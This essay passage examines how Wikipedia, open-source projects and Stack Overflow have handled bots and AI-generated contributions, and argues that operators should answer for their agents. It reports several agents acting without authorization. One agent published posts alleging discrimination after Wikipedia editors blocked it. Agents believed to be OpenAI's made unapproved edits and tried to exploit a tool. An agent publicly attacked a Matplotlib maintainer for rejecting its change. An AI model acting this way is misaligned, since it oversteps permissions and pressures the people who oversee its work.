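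One of the best-known bots, ClueBot NG, detects vandalism and undoes it, often within seconds. It stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these breakdowns as a natural experiment in their 2013 paper "When the Levee Breaks". Without the bot, bad edits lasted almost twice as long, but people and other programs did eventually undo them. Unlike the drivers, Wikipedia's editors still had their norm against vandalism and knew how to enforce it. This might have been harder to keep up if the bot had been gone for years.

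Effective enforcement can also harm a community. Halfaker, Geiger and two colleagues argued in 2013 that the way Wikipedia defended itself had damaged its growth. The number of active editors on the English site peaked in 2007 and fell by about a third over the next several years. Well-meaning newcomers became more likely to have their first edits rejected, often by editors using software that let them undo a change and send a standard warning in a few clicks. Newcomers treated this way were less likely to stay. The written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

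Other factors may have contributed to the decline, such as there being fewer obvious articles left to write. Still, it is plausible that someone whose first contribution is removed with an automatic warning will not make a second. The norms here were neither missing nor weak, and the machines followed them. The people who chose and used the tools were responsible for the harm to newcomers, since they decided how many good edits they were willing to lose. ClueBot NG's operators have made this choice explicitly. They once let it reject up to 0.25% of good edits, and it caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and it caught only about 40%.

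### Wikipedia and AI-written text

Language models created a different problem. They let anyone produce a convincing article in seconds, while checking its sources can still take an editor an hour. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed to let administrators quickly delete pages that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports exceptions for polishing one's own text and help with translation.

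Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the site didn't trust AI enough to let it edit directly. In Kitson (2026), *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Wales calls the problem of invented facts "very, very bad", even though newer models have reduced it. But he thinks agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), volunteers were still adjusting how they detected AI text that October. Such a ban depends heavily on editors' honesty, because an editor who posts a careful AI draft under her own name may never be caught.

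Some agents have ignored the approval rules. InternetUA describes an agent, TomWikiAssist, that published posts complaining of discrimination against AI after editors blocked it for editing without permission. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that the agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The edits were not on pages that ordinary readers see, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) reports that the foundation was nevertheless "deeply concerned" about rogue agents.

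Wikipedia's norms for bots were not enough in these cases because they work best when operators come forward and ask for permission. In its statement, the foundation treats OpenAI as responsible, but it took about five months after the outage to publish its findings, and even then it could say only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's.

### Open-source projects and the flood of contributions

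Anyone can read the code of an open-source program and propose changes to it. A few maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Writing a useful change used to take skill and hours of work, which kept out most people who weren't serious, much as communes' demanding requirements were supposed to keep out free riders. AI tools have removed most of the effort of writing a change, but maintainers still have to put in the effort of reviewing it.

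The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on billions of devices, paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. The maintainers threatened to ban people who sent worthless AI reports, but more kept coming. In January 2026, instead of relying on a norm against bad reports, they reduced the temptation to send them by announcing that they would stop paying rewards.

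The problem was partly how people used AI. In September 2025, a researcher who had used AI tools carefully sent curl a list of possible flaws that led to about fifty fixes. This helps explain why projects have disagreed about how strict to be about AI use.

| Project | Date | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, an operating system | April 2024 | Forbids contributions made with AI tools |
| QEMU, which simulates computers | June 2025 | Rejects contributions that include AI-generated code |
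| Fedora, an operating system | October 2025 | Allows AI help if the contributor takes responsibility, and asks for disclosure of significant use |
| LLVM, which translates code for processors | January 2026 | Allows AI help if a person has reviewed the result, and forbids agents that act without a person's approval |
| tldraw, a drawing tool | January 2026 | Automatically closes changes proposed by outsiders |

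The first four policies adapt existing norms about who may contribute and who answers for the result. The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, are especially clear on responsibility. Contributors already had to sign each change to certify their right to submit it. Under guidance from around the start of 2026, AI agents must not add this signature, because only a person can legally certify that right. The person who signs takes responsibility for the code, even if a machine wrote it.

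This solution depends on someone being willing to sign. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a change from an autonomous AI agent. The project required that a person understand each contribution, and the maintainers had reserved this task for human beginners. The agent responded by publishing an article that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and later apologized. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack him.

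Matplotlib had a suitable norm, and Shambaugh enforced it by refusing the agent's change. But this didn't stop the agent from trying to damage his reputation, and he couldn't hold its anonymous operator to account.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had unusually strong norms. Members expected people to search for an existing answer before asking, to keep questions precise, and to avoid chatting. They voted on posts and closed questions that broke the rules. Volunteer moderators banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When the company that owns the site restricted how they could enforce this ban, many moderators went on strike from June to August 2023.

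The ban kept machine answers off the site but couldn't stop people from asking a machine instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was worse at answering. They found no significant change in the quality of posts. The site received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

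Some of this decline had other causes. The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT, and many programmers blamed the site's strict and sometimes unfriendly moderation. Gordon Burtch and colleagues reported in 2024 that programming forums on Reddit, where people also go to socialise, had not declined similarly. This suggests that people stay in a community partly for company, and that enforcing useful rules may not keep them if it makes the place unpleasant.

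Stack Overflow's norms were insufficient because they governed how people behaved on the site but gave them little reason to visit it. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead breaks no rule and gets her answer sooner, but nobody else can read it later. Chatbots learned partly from public answers, and if everyone does this, people and machines will have fewer new ones to learn from. No individual user or machine is responsible for that in the way that someone who posts a false AI answer is responsible for posting it. Some members blamed the company, and tried to delete their answers after it agreed in May 2024 to supply data to OpenAI.

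Whether the community has persisted depends on how one defines it. The programmers are still programming and the company still exists, but people have nearly stopped asking strangers for help on the site.

### Operators or agents

When a machine breaks a rule, Wikipedia and the Linux kernel project both hold a person responsible. One advantage is that the operator has money and a reputation to lose, even if the agent cares about neither, and can change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Another is that the community doesn't have to decide whether a copy of an agent should answer for what the original did.

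People also treat machines better when they know that a person benefits. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) varied who received a machine's earnings in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were considerably more generous, and more inclined to return favours, when they knew the money went to a person. So identifying the people who operate machines may encourage others to extend their norms to those machines, as well as making breaches easier to punish.

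But an operator can't watch everything an agent does. Checking a thousand edits a day, at a minute each, would take her almost seventeen hours. Wikipedia's older bots were easier to oversee because each did one narrow task that editors could test in advance. A general-purpose agent may meet situations that no trial included, such as a task that maintainers are saving for beginners. Its operator may not know about the norm of leaving such tasks alone, so the agent has to recognise it and comply without being told. Punishing the operator afterwards might make her more careful, but it wouldn't undo an attack the agent had made on someone's reputation.

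These points support requiring the agent to follow the community's norms and its operator to answer for its failures. Only the agent is there to follow the norms from moment to moment, and blocking it achieves little if the operator can open another account for it.

When a community can neither count on an agent's good behaviour nor reach its operator, it may have to use built-in constraints, as tldraw did. But closing every outsider's contribution also turns away careful people who might have become maintainers.
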